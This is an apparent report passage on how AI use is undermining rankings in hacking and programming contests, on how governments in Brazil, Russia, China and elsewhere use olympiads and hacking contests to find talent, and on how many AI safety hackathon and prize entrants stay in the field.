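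유 took the 18th place as a sign that AI had yet to overtake people, but that judgement may already be out of date. In December 2026, *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (Kovacs, 2026) reported that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, had beaten the hardest test environment the UK's AI Security Institute had built, though this was a laboratory test and not a contest. *网络安全的AlphaGo时刻，或从这466场Agent对局开始* (新浪科技, 2026) reports that models also often score above 80% on standard collections of CTF-style problems.

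### Why an online ranking stops showing skill

When contestants can submit AI work, each scores roughly the higher of their own result and the AI's. If the AI can solve 18 of 20 problems, a beginner who could solve 3 alone and an expert who could solve 17 alone both score 18. The ranking then separates only those who can solve the other two problems or who finish first.

A ranking can lose most of its meaning even if most entrants are honest. Suppose a contest has 1,000 entrants, of whom 20 can solve the hardest problem unaided. If a tenth of the other 980 secretly use AI that can solve it, another 98 people get credit for it. Only 20 of the 118 people credited, or 17%, solved it themselves.

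In a round on the programming site Codeforces around September 2025, more people solved a problem worth 4,500 points than one worth 3,000. Um_nik, who coordinated the round, blames competitors who broke the rules by using AI, which happened to do well on the harder problem. Many honest competitors saw how many people had solved the harder problem, assumed it was easy and skipped problems that would have suited them better.

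The best data come from picoCTF, Carnegie Mellon University's contest for beginners. *Skill or Shortcut?* (Kearns, Jones and colleagues, 2026) compared six years of its results. The contest ran for ten days in 2025 and 2026 and fourteen days before that.

| Year | Hard problems solved by teams ranked 6th to 50th | Points between 1st and 50th place |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 71% | 5,150 |
| 2022 | 92% | 1,000 |
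| 2023 | 79% | 1,800 |
| 2024 | 88% | 1,500 |
| 2025 | 81% | 1,500 |
| 2026 | 100% | 0 |

In 2026 the top 50 teams each solved every problem, so only speed separated them. The median time before anyone solved a hard problem was 5 minutes, compared with between 40 and 340 minutes in earlier years.

Kearns and colleagues couldn't see who used AI, so they considered other explanations. They say the problems were no easier than before, and that leaked answers would have shown up as late bursts of correct answers from weaker teams. They also argue that a more talented group of entrants would have raised everyone's results, but returning entrants improved less than returning entrants had in the past. This last argument is weak, because talented newcomers would push returning entrants down the ranking even if those entrants were improving. But talent alone can hardly explain why new problems were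 solved in five minutes when similar ones used to take an hour or more, so AI is by far the most likely cause.

Online rankings are now harder for employers to interpret. The Include Security employee who wrote about BSidesSF came fifth in 2025, playing alone, and estimated that they would have come about 75th in 2026 without AI. An employer comparing those two results could wrongly conclude that the player's skill had fallen sharply. In kabir.au's *The CTF scene is dead* (2026), a player from a leading international team argues that hiring people for their CTF results makes less and less sense. Nobody seems to have measured whether employers have stopped hiring on that basis.

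Kaggle has the same weakness, because its hidden test data can't show who wrote the code. AI help isn't a problem for a company that only wants accurate predictions, or for a shared task meant to find the best method. But it makes the ranking less useful to people who want to judge the entrants.

### What a supervised exam still shows

AI companies received the 2026 IMO problems only after the human contestants had sat the exam, so a perfect score from one of those seven people is as impressive as it was in 2025. But it may become a weaker predictor of later research. Agarwal and Gaule found the link between IMO scores and later research in people who competed between 1981 and 2000. If AI takes over more of the work of finding proofs, mathematicians may need other strengths, such as choosing good questions, which an exam with six set problems doesn't test.

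How well a supervised final sorts people also depends on how they qualify for it. kabir.au points out that if teams using AI win the easier online qualifiers for the hardest CTF finals, fewer skilled people will reach the problems that AI still can't solve. To prevent this, organisers would have to supervise the earlier rounds too, which olympiads can do by holding them in schools.

### What happens to beginners

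Beginners could once see themselves climb a ranking, join better teams and climb further. kabir.au argues that AI has broken this progression, because honest beginners see no reward for their effort and those who turn to AI too early never develop the skills it replaces. In *So many cheaters* (Ruzgar, 2026), a Codeforces user describes finally feeling good about a contest after a run of bad ones, then finding pages of entries that looked AI-written.

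We can't tell from one complaint how many people give up. But Ellison and Swanson found that near misses put some pupils off American mathematics contests. An honest entrant pushed below a cutoff by people using AI may react similarly.

Nearly half of active first-time picoCTF entrants solved at least one hard problem in 2026, up from between 20% and 26% in 2021, 2023 and 2024. But success that comes mostly from AI may teach beginners less and give them less reason to come back. Kearns and colleagues cite research showing that people who do better with AI's help don't reliably do better without it.

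They also found that 84% of 800 people who competed in both 2021 and 2022 improved their position relative to the field, compared with 41% of 3,824 people whose second contest came after 2023. This may mean that people who rely on AI learn less, or only that newcomers had become stronger, so that returners who learned as much as before gained fewer places. The earlier group is also a doubtful baseline, because all of them returned in 2022, when the organisers had expanded the set of problems. Neither figure measures retention, because both leave out people who never came back.

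Changes in the number of entrants are also hard to interpret. picoCTF had 39,349 participants in 2019 and 14,286 in 2026, but since late 2020 people have been able to practise on its problems all year without entering the contest. The number of teams appears to have fallen from 10,460 in 2025 to 2,978 in 2026, but the two sources probably count teams differently, since 10,460 teams at the 2026 average of almost five people each would have meant about 50,000 people.

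Some experienced players seem to be leaving. According to kabir.au, several of the strongest CTF teams have stopped competing or play with far fewer people, and PlaidCTF no longer runs. Experienced players run clubs, write problems and help newcomers, so their departure could hurt recruitment even if beginners keep signing up.

### Bans, separate rankings and harder problems

Codeforces restricted AI in September 2024. Under the rules posted by MikeMirzayanov, competitors may use it for routine code but not to work out a solution or fix a rejected one. The site looks for entries with matching code, which can catch two people who submit the same AI answer but not someone who takes only the idea from AI and writes their own code. After the disputed round in 2025, Codeforces removed most of the suspected cheaters, but Um_nik thought some of the methods were questionable and several innocent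 people may have lost their results.

The organisers of RITSEC CTF, a university contest, tried a much stricter ban in 2026. In sylvie.fyi's *ritsec 2026* (2026), one of them describes how they asked suspicious teams to explain their solutions and disqualified teams that had submitted answers an AI had plainly made up. They disqualified just over 100 of about 800 teams, including 28 of the 36 teams from CTFtime's world top 50 that took part.

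More teams probably used AI than were caught, because the organisers mainly checked the top of the scoreboard. They also caught careless teams most easily, since a team that read its AI's answers before submitting them would have looked less suspicious. About twenty teams appealed, and one succeeded. Two of the banned teams appeared to belong to AI companies, Anthropic and Z.ai. The organiser considers the ban largely successful but doubts that it would suit most contests, and thinks the same methods may not work in six months.

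KalmarCTF relied on trust instead. Teams that declared they had made little use of AI could appear on a separate scoreboard. It offered no prizes, so teams had little reason to lie, and players largely welcomed it. But an employer can't rely much on a ranking based on self-reported AI use.

Organisers can also write harder problems. In April 2026, Include Security reported that AI still couldn't solve most problems at the hardest contests, such as DEF CON's, without human help. That may change, and a contest hard enough to stop AI may have no problems a beginner can solve. Some problems written to confuse AI are also tedious for people.

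### A volunteer project that closed

The volunteer project decomp.dev was not a contest, but it too used public scores to keep people motivated. Its members rebuilt the source code of old video games, which could take a team years, and progress bars showed how much of each game they had finished. In October 2026 the site announced that it was closing. Koebler (2026), in *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down Because AI Has Made It*, quotes the site's administrator, known as Encounter, as saying that "the community aspect of decompilation has been broken" by AI.

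Encounter accepts that AI speeds up the work when people guide and check it. But outsiders used AI to finish other people's projects or rushed out poor versions of them, and the progress bars became a "hollow numbers game". People who wanted the games got them sooner, but volunteers had less reason to spend years working together. This is one administrator's account. Rétrologie's *decomp.dev, qui suit les décompilations, ferme son index* specifies that the site's public index is what is closing, and some volunteers may well carry on elsewhere.

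### The case for letting AI in

Security professionals were still arguing about this in late October 2026, when TrustedSec's podcast episode *Three Flags and a Funeral* discussed whether AI was the end of CTFs or their next stage. One argument for allowing AI is that it lets more people take part, since a pupil with no expert to ask can now get an explanation at any hour. Half of the American school teams in picoCTF solved at least one hard problem in 2026, up from about a fifth the year before.

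Hack The Box's figures suggest that AI helps weaker teams more but that stronger teams are more likely to use it. At NeuroGrid, teams with AI solved problems at 3.2 times the rate of teams without it, but only 1.69 times among the top 5%. In the company's main 2026 contest, where AI was optional, 17 of the top 25 teams had registered an AI agent (a program that works on problems by itself), compared with only 54 teams in the whole contest. If this pattern holds, AI could widen the gap between experts and beginners even though beginners have more to gain. Money may widen it further, since teams that can pay for more AI can finish faster.

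Another argument is that contests should set tasks closer to professional security work. Unlike a CTF player, a professional looking for weaknesses in a company's systems has to decide where to search, whether a finding matters and how to explain it to the client. Include Security argues that this work still needs experienced people. Some organisers have already changed their problems. In March 2026 the iCTF, a contest for school pupils and undergraduates, added problems that entrants could solve only by building an AI agent. Carnegie Mellon is developing problems that require an explanation as well as an answer. It is also developing events in classrooms and clubs, where people can see how others work.

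Judging explanations takes far more time than checking flags. Questioning each of picoCTF's 2,978 teams for ten minutes would take about 500 hours, while questioning only the top 50 would take just over eight. Organisers could make the top of an online ranking trustworthy again with modest effort, but this would do little for honest beginners further down.

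## How do states use contests to find talent, and what do they get?

Governments use contests to find gifted pupils, fill university places, recruit for their security services and get companies and researchers to work on public problems. School olympiads are good at finding gifted pupils, but many of the best later move abroad. Hacking contests give states useful work as well as possible recruits, though no security service seems to publish how many contestants it has hired.

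### Brazil's search for gifted pupils

Brazil's olympiad for public schools, OBMEP, reaches almost every town in the country. According to the *2024 Retrospective* from IMPA, the federal mathematics institute that runs the contest, 18.5 million pupils from 56,513 schools took part that year. They competed for 8,450 national medals, about one for every 2,200 pupils.

The first round compares pupils only with their schoolmates. Moreira explains that IMPA sends out the exam, teachers mark it, and each school puts forward its top 5%. Pupils at weak schools therefore don't have to beat the best-taught pupils in the country to reach the second round. A single national cutoff would select more children who already have good teachers and fewer who might do well with better teaching. The second round ranks everyone on a common exam, with a minimum number of silver and bronze medals for each state.

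Medallists can join a follow-up programme in advanced mathematics, so the state trains talented pupils as well as identifying them. Some were also coached before the exam. Pupils at one school in Cocal dos Alves, in the state of Piauí, won four gold medals in each of two successive years, which IMPA attributes partly to a training programme led by a teacher, Antônio Amaral. Coaching makes a medal a worse measure of untrained ability, but a government that wants more pupils to be good at mathematics may welcome it, especially as IMPA offers training materials free online.

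It is harder to show that the olympiad improves mathematics teaching in general. IMPA cites research in which pupils who took part gained an average of 1.91 points in mathematics compared with pupils at schools that didn't enter. But 89% of eligible schools entered when Moreira wrote, so the rest were a small and probably unusual group, whose teachers may have been less keen on mathematics from the start.

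Moreira's comparison of narrow winners and losers is more reliable. From the rise in enrolment at selective universities, Moreira estimates that a certificate adds roughly 39 reais a year to the average classmate's future earnings. A winner has about 30 classmates, so together they gain 1,170 reais a year, or about 15% of Brazil's income per person. This assumes that graduates earn more because of their degrees and not because they were already more able. And if selective universities have a fixed number of places, each classmate who gets in keeps someone else out, so the country gains less than the classmates do.

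### University places for olympiad winners in Russia

Most Russian students get into university through a standard national exam, but the most selective universities also admit olympiad winners. *Olympiads* (Fedorovykh, 2021) describes hundreds of these contests, in every school subject and in fields such as robotics and business. Universities mostly decide for themselves which awards to accept. In 2021, winners made up 46% of new students at the Moscow Institute of Physics and Technology and 30% at the Higher School of Economics (HSE), according to *Exploring the Role of School Olympiads in University Admissions and Their Impact* (2025).

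Olympiad winners seem to do well at university. *Эффективность ЕГЭ и олимпиад как инструмента отбора абитуриентов* (Peresetsky and Davtyan, 2011) found that winners in an HSE economics programme performed substantially better than other students. A university can use this result to select students even if the olympiad didn't cause the difference, because it only needs to predict who will succeed. But to decide whether to admit more winners, it should compare students who won the easiest olympiads it accepts with those who only just got in by exam, rather than look at the average winner.

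Some olympiad winners are later expelled from selective universities. For *Why School Olympiad Winners Are Excluded from Highly Selective Universities* (2024), Gorbunova, Mayukova and colleagues interviewed olympiad organisers and students of mathematics and computer science at a university where winners had taken a rapidly growing share of the state-funded places. They found that winners were expelled for both personal and institutional reasons, and recommended ways to reduce expulsions. Interviews can't show whether winners are more or less likely to drop out than other students.

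Schools have strong reasons to coach for these contests. The Loop's *How Russia's educational 'Olympiads' end up spreading anti-regime attitudes* reports that winners of the national final receive 500,000 roubles (about $5,500), and that results affect a school's ranking, its subsidies and its teachers' pay. Chernenko and Romanenko's *Doomed to success* draws on interviews with students who entered university through olympiads. It treats preparation as a form of tracking, in which family and school help to set a pupil's route to university. If 46% of places go to winners, a talented pupil whose school doesn't prepare anyone for olympiads has to compete for the other 54%. Russia's system gives universities strong students, but it is therefore probably worse than Brazil's at finding talent in ordinary schools.

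### Do states keep the people they find?

Yuret found that roughly half of the IMO medallists from 1986 to 2005 ended up working abroad. The United States gains most from this. *Why U.S. Immigration Barriers Matter for the Global Advancement of Science* reports that five times as many medallists from the 1981–2000 contests live there as competed for it.

The same paper includes a 2019 survey of 610 former IMO contestants, most of them recent. They were asked where they took their first degree and where they would have gone if they could have studied anywhere.

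| Contestants from | | Home country | United States | Britain | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developing countries | Studied | 51% | 25% | 6% | 18% |
| | Wanted to study | 11% | 66% | 15% | 8% |
| Advanced countries | Studied | 79% | 6% | 12% | 3% |
| | Wanted to study | 51% | 21% | 25% | 3% |

Developing countries keep many of their contestants only because those contestants can't afford to leave. Among people from these countries who hadn't applied to American universities, 57% gave tuition or living costs as a very important reason. Only 11–15% of respondents in either group called the immigration climate a very important reason. The survey went out through each country's IMO representatives, some of whom didn't pass it on, so people who had stayed in touch with the olympiad were probably more likely to answer.

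Medallists who migrate publish more. The paper compares people from the same country who competed in the same year and got the same score, counting their mathematics publications weighted by citations. It estimates that migrants to the United States have about 5.2 times the output of those who stayed (e^1.653, where 1.653 is the model's coefficient). The figure is about 2.8 for migrants to Britain and 3.2 for migrants to other countries.

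The real gap may be smaller. The researchers could trace only 55% of the medallists and assumed that the rest still lived at home. Most of the missing 45% had probably left academia and published little, which would lower the average for those counted as staying. The people who moved may also have been the keenest on research. But the published version, *Why U.S. immigration matters for the global advancement of science* (Agarwal, Ganguli and colleagues, 2022), attributes most of the difference to academics in the United States being more productive than academics who stayed at home. Because that comparison is between academics, it would be less affected by untraced medallists who had left research.

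Agarwal and colleagues estimate that removing barriers to migration could raise the scientific output of future contestants by up to 50%. Even if they are right, the gain would go to science as a whole, and the country that found and trained the contestants would lose more of them. That country could instead pay for good degrees at home. In their 2024 study of science olympiads, they suggest using olympiad results more widely to award scholarships, which would also help medallists who don't want to leave.

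Some supporters of scholarships abroad argue that they also help the home country, because the chance to leave encourages younger pupils to study harder. Center for Global Development's *Big idea* makes this argument for one such programme and says that interest in its preparatory courses rose after the scholarships were announced. The increase is a reasonable sign of motivation, but the claim comes from people who run the programme and doesn't show how much the pupils learned or how many later stayed.

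China used to keep more of its medallists. xquant estimates in *Where have the International Math Olympiad Gold Medallists Ended Up?* that the share of all gold medallists who study at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) has risen from zero in 1995 to about half. Some are Chinese students who leave Peking University after two years to finish their degrees at MIT. xquant's data are incomplete, but Yuret also found that MIT had educated more foreign medallists than any country except the United States.

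### Countries that improved at the IMO

A government that wants to do better at the IMO can succeed, though few countries reach the top. Lee (2025), in *From Medals to Momentum*, compared results from the early 2000s with those of the 2020s. Of the countries in the top third at the start, 90% were still there 20 years later. About 11% of the middle third had moved to the top third, including France, Italy and Mongolia, and 40% of the bottom third had moved to the middle, including the Philippines and Tunisia. These positions are relative, so a country can rise only if others fall or new ones join below it.

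In countries that improved, later contestants were more likely to win medals, study abroad and attend one of the world's top 100 universities. This benefits the contestants but may disappoint a ministry that paid for their training in the hope of gaining scientists. The pattern does not show that better training helped contestants get into foreign universities, since rising incomes or better schools could have improved both the scores and the chances of going abroad. The Global Talent Fund, which published the paper, supports olympiad talent and so has an interest in the findings.

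A national olympiad can be worth running even if all six members of the country's IMO team emigrate every year. Brazil, for example, would still have thousands of other medallists, most of whom would probably stay. A small country that trains only a handful of pupils has much more to lose.

### The size of China's hacking-contest system

*Capture the (red) flag* (Cary and Benincasa, 2024) identified 129 hacking contests held in China since 2004, of which 54 recur every year. Most of the recurring ones attract a few hundred to 2,000 participants a year. The ten largest have more than 100,000 participants between them.

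That total counts participations, not people, and the data behind it can't show how many people return. Cary and Benincasa give the example of a team of ten students that replaces two graduates with two new students the next year. Only 12 people have taken part, but the data show 20. Someone who enters five contests in one year also counts five times, so if everyone did that, 100,000 participations would be 20,000 people. Where organisers gave only the number of teams, the researchers assumed four people in each.

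Chinese hackers had formed a community before the state took much interest in contests. RUSI notes that contests and university courses were still rare in the 2000s, when the early "red hacker" groups were active. Interest grew after Blue Lotus, a team from Tsinghua University, reached the DEF CON final in 2013 and another Chinese team, Keen, won at Pwn2Own in 2014. Blue Lotus then founded the XCTF League, now the country's largest CTF league. In its 2024 qualifying rounds, 2,987 teams with more than 11,000 members competed for 24 places in the final.

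In 2018, China's Ministry of Public Security and the Communist Party's cyberspace commission issued rules for hacking contests. They encouraged ministries to promote contests, told hackers to get police permission before competing abroad, and required organisers to report any software flaws that contestants found. They also banned large prizes, though some of the most important contests ignored the ban. State bodies including the Ministry of Education, the army and the Ministry of State Security (the main civilian intelligence agency) now support their own contests.

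| Contest | State connection | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Wangding Cup | Ministry of Public Security | More than 35,000 people in one year |
| Information Security Ironman Triathlon | Ministry of State Security and Ministry of Education | More than 300 universities in 2024 |
| Qiang Wang Cup | An army university | 32 teams in the final |
| Zhujian Cup | A university that does defence work | 200 students from 29 universities |

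Cary and Benincasa also put the Wangding Cup's peak higher, at more than 50,000. They think other countries should learn from China's system but call having so many national contests wasteful.

### What China gets from them

The clearest evidence of recruitment comes from the first Ironman Triathlon, in 2016. Organisers chose 90 students for a three-month training camp, tested them at the end and recommended some to companies in an industry association. Since 2024, anyone who reaches the semi-finals is supposed to be added to a National Cybersecurity Talent Database. But Cary and Benincasa found little evidence of this database, and say the government may keep it private or may never have got it working.

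The evidence is weaker for other contests. The Wangding Cup helps the Ministry of Public Security choose people for a talent programme whose benefits aren't public. Cary and Benincasa found no formal recruitment scheme at the Qiang Wang Cup, though they think the army is unlikely to miss the chance to recruit there. None of this evidence shows how many contestants went to work for the state.

Students who entered the Zhujian Cup had to answer questions about their politics and relatives. They also promised to delete any data they took and any "backdoor" programs they left on the target. An ordinary contest runs on an isolated practice network, where there would be nothing to clean up. Cary and Benincasa therefore suspect that the students attacked a real intelligence target, but acknowledge having no conclusive proof.

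Foreign contestants may also interest the security services. An American student called Matt told Cary and Benincasa that at Real World CTF, a contest in China, two women paid for his group's dinner and then asked for his contact details. He recognised one of them as a member of the contest's staff. Cary and Benincasa describe this as an approach by Chinese intelligence. They may well be right, but Matt later received only one message and deleted it unopened, so he doesn't know what it said.

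The state can benefit even from contestants who never work for it. *From Vegas to Chengdu* (Benincasa, 2024) describes how Chinese law obliges civilian hackers to cooperate with the security agencies, which gain access to "zero-days", flaws that the software's maker doesn't yet know about. Many successful contestants have joined the research laboratories of technology companies or founded start-ups that sell to the government. The Chinese state may still get the flaws they find, whereas security services in countries without such a law usually lose talented hackers who prefer a private salary.

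Flaws revealed at contests can be used to do serious harm. Lawfare mentions two cases in which attackers exploited flaws soon after researchers had revealed them at a contest or conference. The targets were Hong Kong pro-democracy groups and Uyghurs, a Muslim minority whom the Chinese state persecutes. A contestant who enters to win a prize or test their skills may still end up helping with surveillance, a harm that a count of recruits would not include.

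### Recruiting in the United States, Britain and Israel

Lawfare notes that the American system of contests, companies and agencies grew up without central direction. US government contests range from public events to ones for existing staff. *Thank You for Making Cybersecurity Career Week a Success*, a newsletter from NICE, the US government's cybersecurity education programme, reports that more than 450 people entered a CTF about security careers in 2024. It names the winners and claims that the whole week reached 750,000 people, but doesn't report any hires.

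The National Security Agency runs the Codebreaker Challenge, in which university students try to solve problems modelled on the agency's work. The President's Cup, which began in 2019, is open only to federal employees and members of the armed forces, so it can't bring new people into government, though it may encourage those already there to stay.

In 2011, Britain's signals intelligence agency, GCHQ, put a code-breaking puzzle online that led people who solved it to a job advertisement, though they still had to apply in the normal way. The British government also announced up to £20 million for Cyber Discovery, which taught teenagers cybersecurity through online games and challenges and closed in 2021. The programme was at first for pupils as young as 14, and many had years of education ahead when it ended, so the number with jobs at that point would have been a poor measure of its results.

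Israel's foreign intelligence service, the Mossad, has also published online puzzles to attract applicants. But Israel depends less on contests, because most young people have to do military service and the army can test them before they join. Israel also supports Magshimim, a programme that gives selected teenagers outside the main cities several years of training in computing and security, whereas a puzzle mostly finds people who already have the skills.

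None of these agencies seems to publish how many contestants it has hired. It is understandable that they keep the names secret, but an agency could still report, for example, that 5,000 people entered, 200 applied for a job and 12 were hired. It could also ask applicants when they first considered working there, to estimate roughly how many the contest had attracted.

### The AI Cyber Challenge

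DARPA ran its AI Cyber Challenge from 2023 to 2025 to get software that could find and repair security flaws without human help. About 40 teams competed in the 2024 semi-final. Seven won $2 million each and a place in the final, which DARPA held at DEF CON in August 2025.

The organisers hid flaws in copies of real software, and each team's system had to find and fix them by itself. DARPA announced that the seven systems together found 54 of the planted flaws and repaired 43. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted. Team Atlanta, a group from Georgia Tech, Samsung and two South Korean universities, won $4 million. The security companies Trail of Bits and Theori took second and third place.

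The contest produced tools that others can use, because DARPA required the finalists to publish their code. Trail of Bits released a version of its system that runs on a laptop. Theori later offered a commercial product for finding flaws, and DARPA set aside another $1.4 million for teams that got their technology into use in important software. But most members of the highest-ranked teams already worked in security. As with the driverless-vehicle races, the prizes probably did more to draw experts to a new problem than to bring new people into the field.

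At least one team has lasted from one DARPA challenge to the next. Shellphish, a hacking team that began at the University of California, Santa Barbara, came third in the 2016 Cyber Grand Challenge, which was also for automatic systems, and was a finalist in the AI Cyber Challenge nine years later. It had been playing in capture-the-flag hacking contests long before either, so DARPA's challenges gave an existing community something to work on instead of creating one.

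Mayhem, a system from the start-up ForAllSecure, whose founders came from Carnegie Mellon University, won DARPA's contest in 2016. CSET's *Robot Hacking Games* reports that Mayhem then played against 14 human teams at DEF CON and came last, though it led some of them during the first ten hours. ForAllSecure continued to develop Mayhem as a business. China's Wangding Cup now includes an automated contest modelled on DARPA's, which suggests that a government holding a public challenge may help its rivals as well as itself.

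### Who stays away, and who else is recruiting

A state can run an excellent contest and still lose the winners to an employer that pays more. Trading firms sponsor olympiads and invite contestants to apply once they reach university. One commenter on xquant's post had taken part in three olympiads and owned eight T-shirts from Jane Street, one of these firms. The state pays to find these people, so the firm needs to pay only for promotion and a higher salary. Security agencies also can't use harder puzzles to win over skilled people who don't want to work in secret or don't trust the government.

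Contests also miss people who never enter. Girls are a small minority at the IMO, and a separate olympiad can help to find more of them. It doesn't solve the problem of keeping them in the country, because *Career Paths of European Girls’ Mathematical Olympiad (EGMO) Medalists* found no significant difference between girls and comparable boys in how likely they were to move abroad. Brazil holds its first round in pupils' own schools, which reduces the bias towards richer schools. A security contest could also reduce this bias by giving every school a few places in the next round, but it would have to provide computers and a teacher who could help.

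### New AI contests for pupils

Governments have recently started AI contests for young people. In April 2025, President Trump ordered the creation of a Presidential AI Challenge, which opened to American school pupils that August. India's government announced the YUVAi Global Youth Challenge, for people aged 13 to 21, ahead of its AI summit in February 2026. In both contests, entrants work on projects that apply AI to practical problems, so pupils who dislike exams may prefer these contests to an olympiad.

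Projects are a less reliable way to identify talent, because pupils can get a lot of help from parents, teachers or AI, and judges have time to question only the finalists. A government that mainly wants pupils to become interested in AI may not mind. One that wants to choose people for scholarships or jobs would need a supervised round. It would also have to wait for the results, since a 15-year-old who entered in 2026 won't normally finish a first degree until the early 2030s.

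## Who has stayed in AI safety after entering a contest?

AI safety researchers try to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, for example by testing what the systems can do and making them pursue the goals people intend. The field is small, so even a few recruits matter.

Apart Research, which runs AI safety hackathons, had counted 30 placements in the field by November 2025, from more than 5,000 participants. Other organisers rarely publish such a count. Weekend hackathons are open to almost anyone and attract many newcomers. The field also has prizes for essays and research ideas, but many of the winners were already doing AI safety research or something close to it. Technical contests at conferences work much like shared tasks.

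### From 5,000 participants to 30 placements

At an Apart hackathon, teams have a weekend to investigate a question in AI safety and write a short report. Apart invites the most promising to its Studio, where they spend four to six weeks turning the project into a research proposal. The last stage is a part-time fellowship of four to six months, which is meant to end in a published paper. Apart Research gave these totals in November 2025, after 45 hackathons:

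| | Number | Compared with 5,000 participants |
|---|---|---|
| Reports submitted | 485 | 1 for every 10 people |
| Fellows | 105 | 2.1% |
| Placements | 30 | 0.6% |

Teams wrote the 485 reports, so more than 485 people contributed to one. Teams averaged 2.3 people at one event described below and about 3 at another. If those sizes are typical, between 1,100 and 1,500 people submitted a report, or 22–30% of participants, and the 30 placements equal 2–3% of submitters. If all 30 went to fellows, 29% of fellows found a position, but some of the 30 may have been hired straight from a hackathon.

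Conversion also looks lower than it is because many participants joined recently. Apart Research had counted 26 placements and 3,500 participants by mid-2025. About 1,500 more people therefore joined between then and November, too late for most of them to have changed jobs. Dividing the 30 placements by the earlier 3,500 participants gives 0.9%.

Most people leave after the weekend because Apart planned it that way. It describes its programme as having "a wide entry and a narrow exit" and prefers to spend its time on the people and projects with the most potential. It also had about four full-time staff and said it could not support all the qualified people who applied. The number of fellows was 105 in both mid-2025 and November, while the number of participants grew by more than 40%. The 0.6% therefore partly reflects how many people Apart can train, and doesn't show that the other 99.4%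 were unsuitable or lost interest.

Apart has probably missed some placements. It acknowledges that it used to collect little data on participants at local sites, and organisers in Paris, at Georgia Tech and elsewhere have told it about several more career changes. It has not published how many people enter a second hackathon, so retention is unknown. Someone who entered three hackathons may also count as three of the 5,000.

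Apart Research reported in an earlier funding appeal that, after a hackathon, participants felt 9.15 percentage points more likely to work on AI safety. If all 5,000 participants had actually become that much more likely to do so, the hackathons would have added more than 450 people to the field, 15 times the number of placements. Some of the difference may be people who are still studying or whom Apart lost track of. But people who have just enjoyed a weekend hackathon are likely to overestimate how much it will change their careers.

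The hackathons have continued to grow. *The AI × Biosecurity Research Hackathon* (Hoelscher-Obermaier, Raldúa Veuthey and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 500 people from 26 countries took part in a hackathon on AI manipulation in January 2026 and submitted 70 projects. The organisers invited the best teams to present posters at a workshop in Paris the next month. This gave some teams a reason to keep working after the weekend and a chance to meet researchers, but there is no count yet of how many continued after Paris.

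### Six people who stayed

Apart names six people as examples of its success:

| Person | What they did next |
|---|---|
| Sami Jawhar | Joined the technical staff of METR, which tests what AI systems can do |
| Prithvi Shahani | Got a position at Anthropic |
| Luke Marks | Became a research fellow at Anthropic |
| Philip Quirke | Led research at the company Martian and worked for the non-profit FAR.AI |
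| Zainab Ali Majid | Founded Asymmetric Security |
| Cameron Tice | Founded Geodesic Research |

Quirke is the clearest newcomer, an IT professional with no AI experience who went on to produce five papers. Majid came from digital forensics and attributes all her later work in AI security to Apart. Marks says the fellowship saved 1.5 to 2 years. If so, it helped someone already on the way into the field arrive sooner, which is a smaller effect than recruiting someone who would otherwise have spent a whole career elsewhere.

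Jawhar's case shows how a hackathon can serve as a job trial. In March 2024 Apart ran one with METR, which needed people to write test tasks for AI systems and was also hiring. One participant, an entrepreneur with a background in physics and robotics, joined METR soon afterwards, and Apart says this was largely because of the event. (Apart doesn't name this person in its earlier appeal, but the details fit Jawhar.) METR could see his work on a task it cared about, which is better evidence for an employer than a rank on a general leaderboard.

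All six stories come from an organisation that was asking for donations and chose its best cases, so they are weak evidence of how often entrants stay in the field. Several of these people also spent months in the fellowship, so it is hard to know how much the contest contributed.

### Bogotá and Atlanta

A 2026 Apart hackathon had 17 local sites in Latin America, Africa, and Asia and the Pacific. At the Bogotá site, 179 people applied, 33 came on the Friday, and 25 of those submitted a report (76% of attendees and 14% of applicants). Everyone worked in a rented house with meals and mentors, which probably helped because it is harder to drift away from a team when working in person than over video calls.

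Most of the 25 had never done AI safety research. Of the 13 who answered a survey beforehand, only 2 had published any, and 9 had at most taken a course or read about it. Even so, the site's 11 projects won 4 of the 13 awards and honourable mentions, from 216 submissions worldwide. Newcomers can evidently produce good work in a weekend, at least by hackathon standards.

The Bogotá group's future depends heavily on one volunteer organiser, a political scientist with a full-time job who has only evenings and weekends to help. The organiser has since held a reunion, posted openings in a chat group and encouraged people to take courses, and hopes to set up a research group. Participants want to continue, but it is too early to know whether the group will survive. The hacking club ENOFLAG was in a similar position after its first contest and survived by meeting every week.

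Yixiong, who co-directs Georgia Tech's AI safety student group, added a safety track to the university's general AI hackathon. About 350 people attended, and 16 teams, with about 50 members in total, entered the safety track. But teams could enter as many tracks as they liked, and only 6 of the 16 projects were solid and relevant. Yixiong estimates that about 100 people at least read the material or came to a talk, and that 20, or 6% of attendees, engaged more seriously with the subject.

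Most of the people behind the six good projects were new to AI safety and might never have signed up for an event devoted to it. A general hackathon can therefore reach people whom a specialist one would miss, though a much smaller share of its entrants care about the topic. Yixiong thinks a stall at the check-in desk and more organisers in the building could have doubled the number of good projects. The retrospective doesn't cover the later careers of the 20 most engaged people, which would be the most informative.

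### Prizes for research ideas

Prizes usually give people weeks or months, and they attract fewer entrants than hackathons but pay much more.

| Prize | Entries | Awards | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Alignment Prize, first round (2017) | over 40 | 6 winners | $15,000 |
| AI Alignment Prize, fourth round (2018) | 10 | 4 prizes | $20,000 |
| Eliciting Latent Knowledge (2022) | 197 | 32 prizes, 24 honourable mentions | $274,000 |
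| Inverse Scaling Prize (2022) | 99 | 11 prizes | $55,000 |
| AI Alignment Awards (2023) | 118 | 7 prizes, plus honourable mentions | $61,000 for the 7 prizes |
| SafeBench (2025) | nearly 100 | 8 prizes | $250,000 |

The Eliciting Latent Knowledge (ELK) prize was the most openly aimed at newcomers. ELK is the problem of training an AI model to answer honestly when it has information that people can't check. The Alignment Research Center explains in *Prizes for ELK proposals* that a major purpose was to help people understand the problem well enough to start contributing. It invited "dumb questions", offered feedback on rough outlines, and promised at least $5,000 for any proposal that its published objections didn't already rule out.

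People who weren't already working on the problem could evidently make considerable progress. The Alignment Research Center was surprised by the number and quality of proposals, but found that most explored approaches it had already considered. This was disappointing for anyone hoping for a breakthrough but more encouraging for recruitment, because entrants who reach the specialists' ideas within a few weeks have understood the problem. The centre rewarded 28% of proposals in some way, far more than a normal contest does. It didn't report how many of these entrants continued to work on the problem.

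There were also fewer entrants than proposals. Alignment Research Center's *ELK First Round Contest Winners* reports that 25 people submitted 30 proposals in the first batch. At that rate, about 160 people would have written all 197 proposals.

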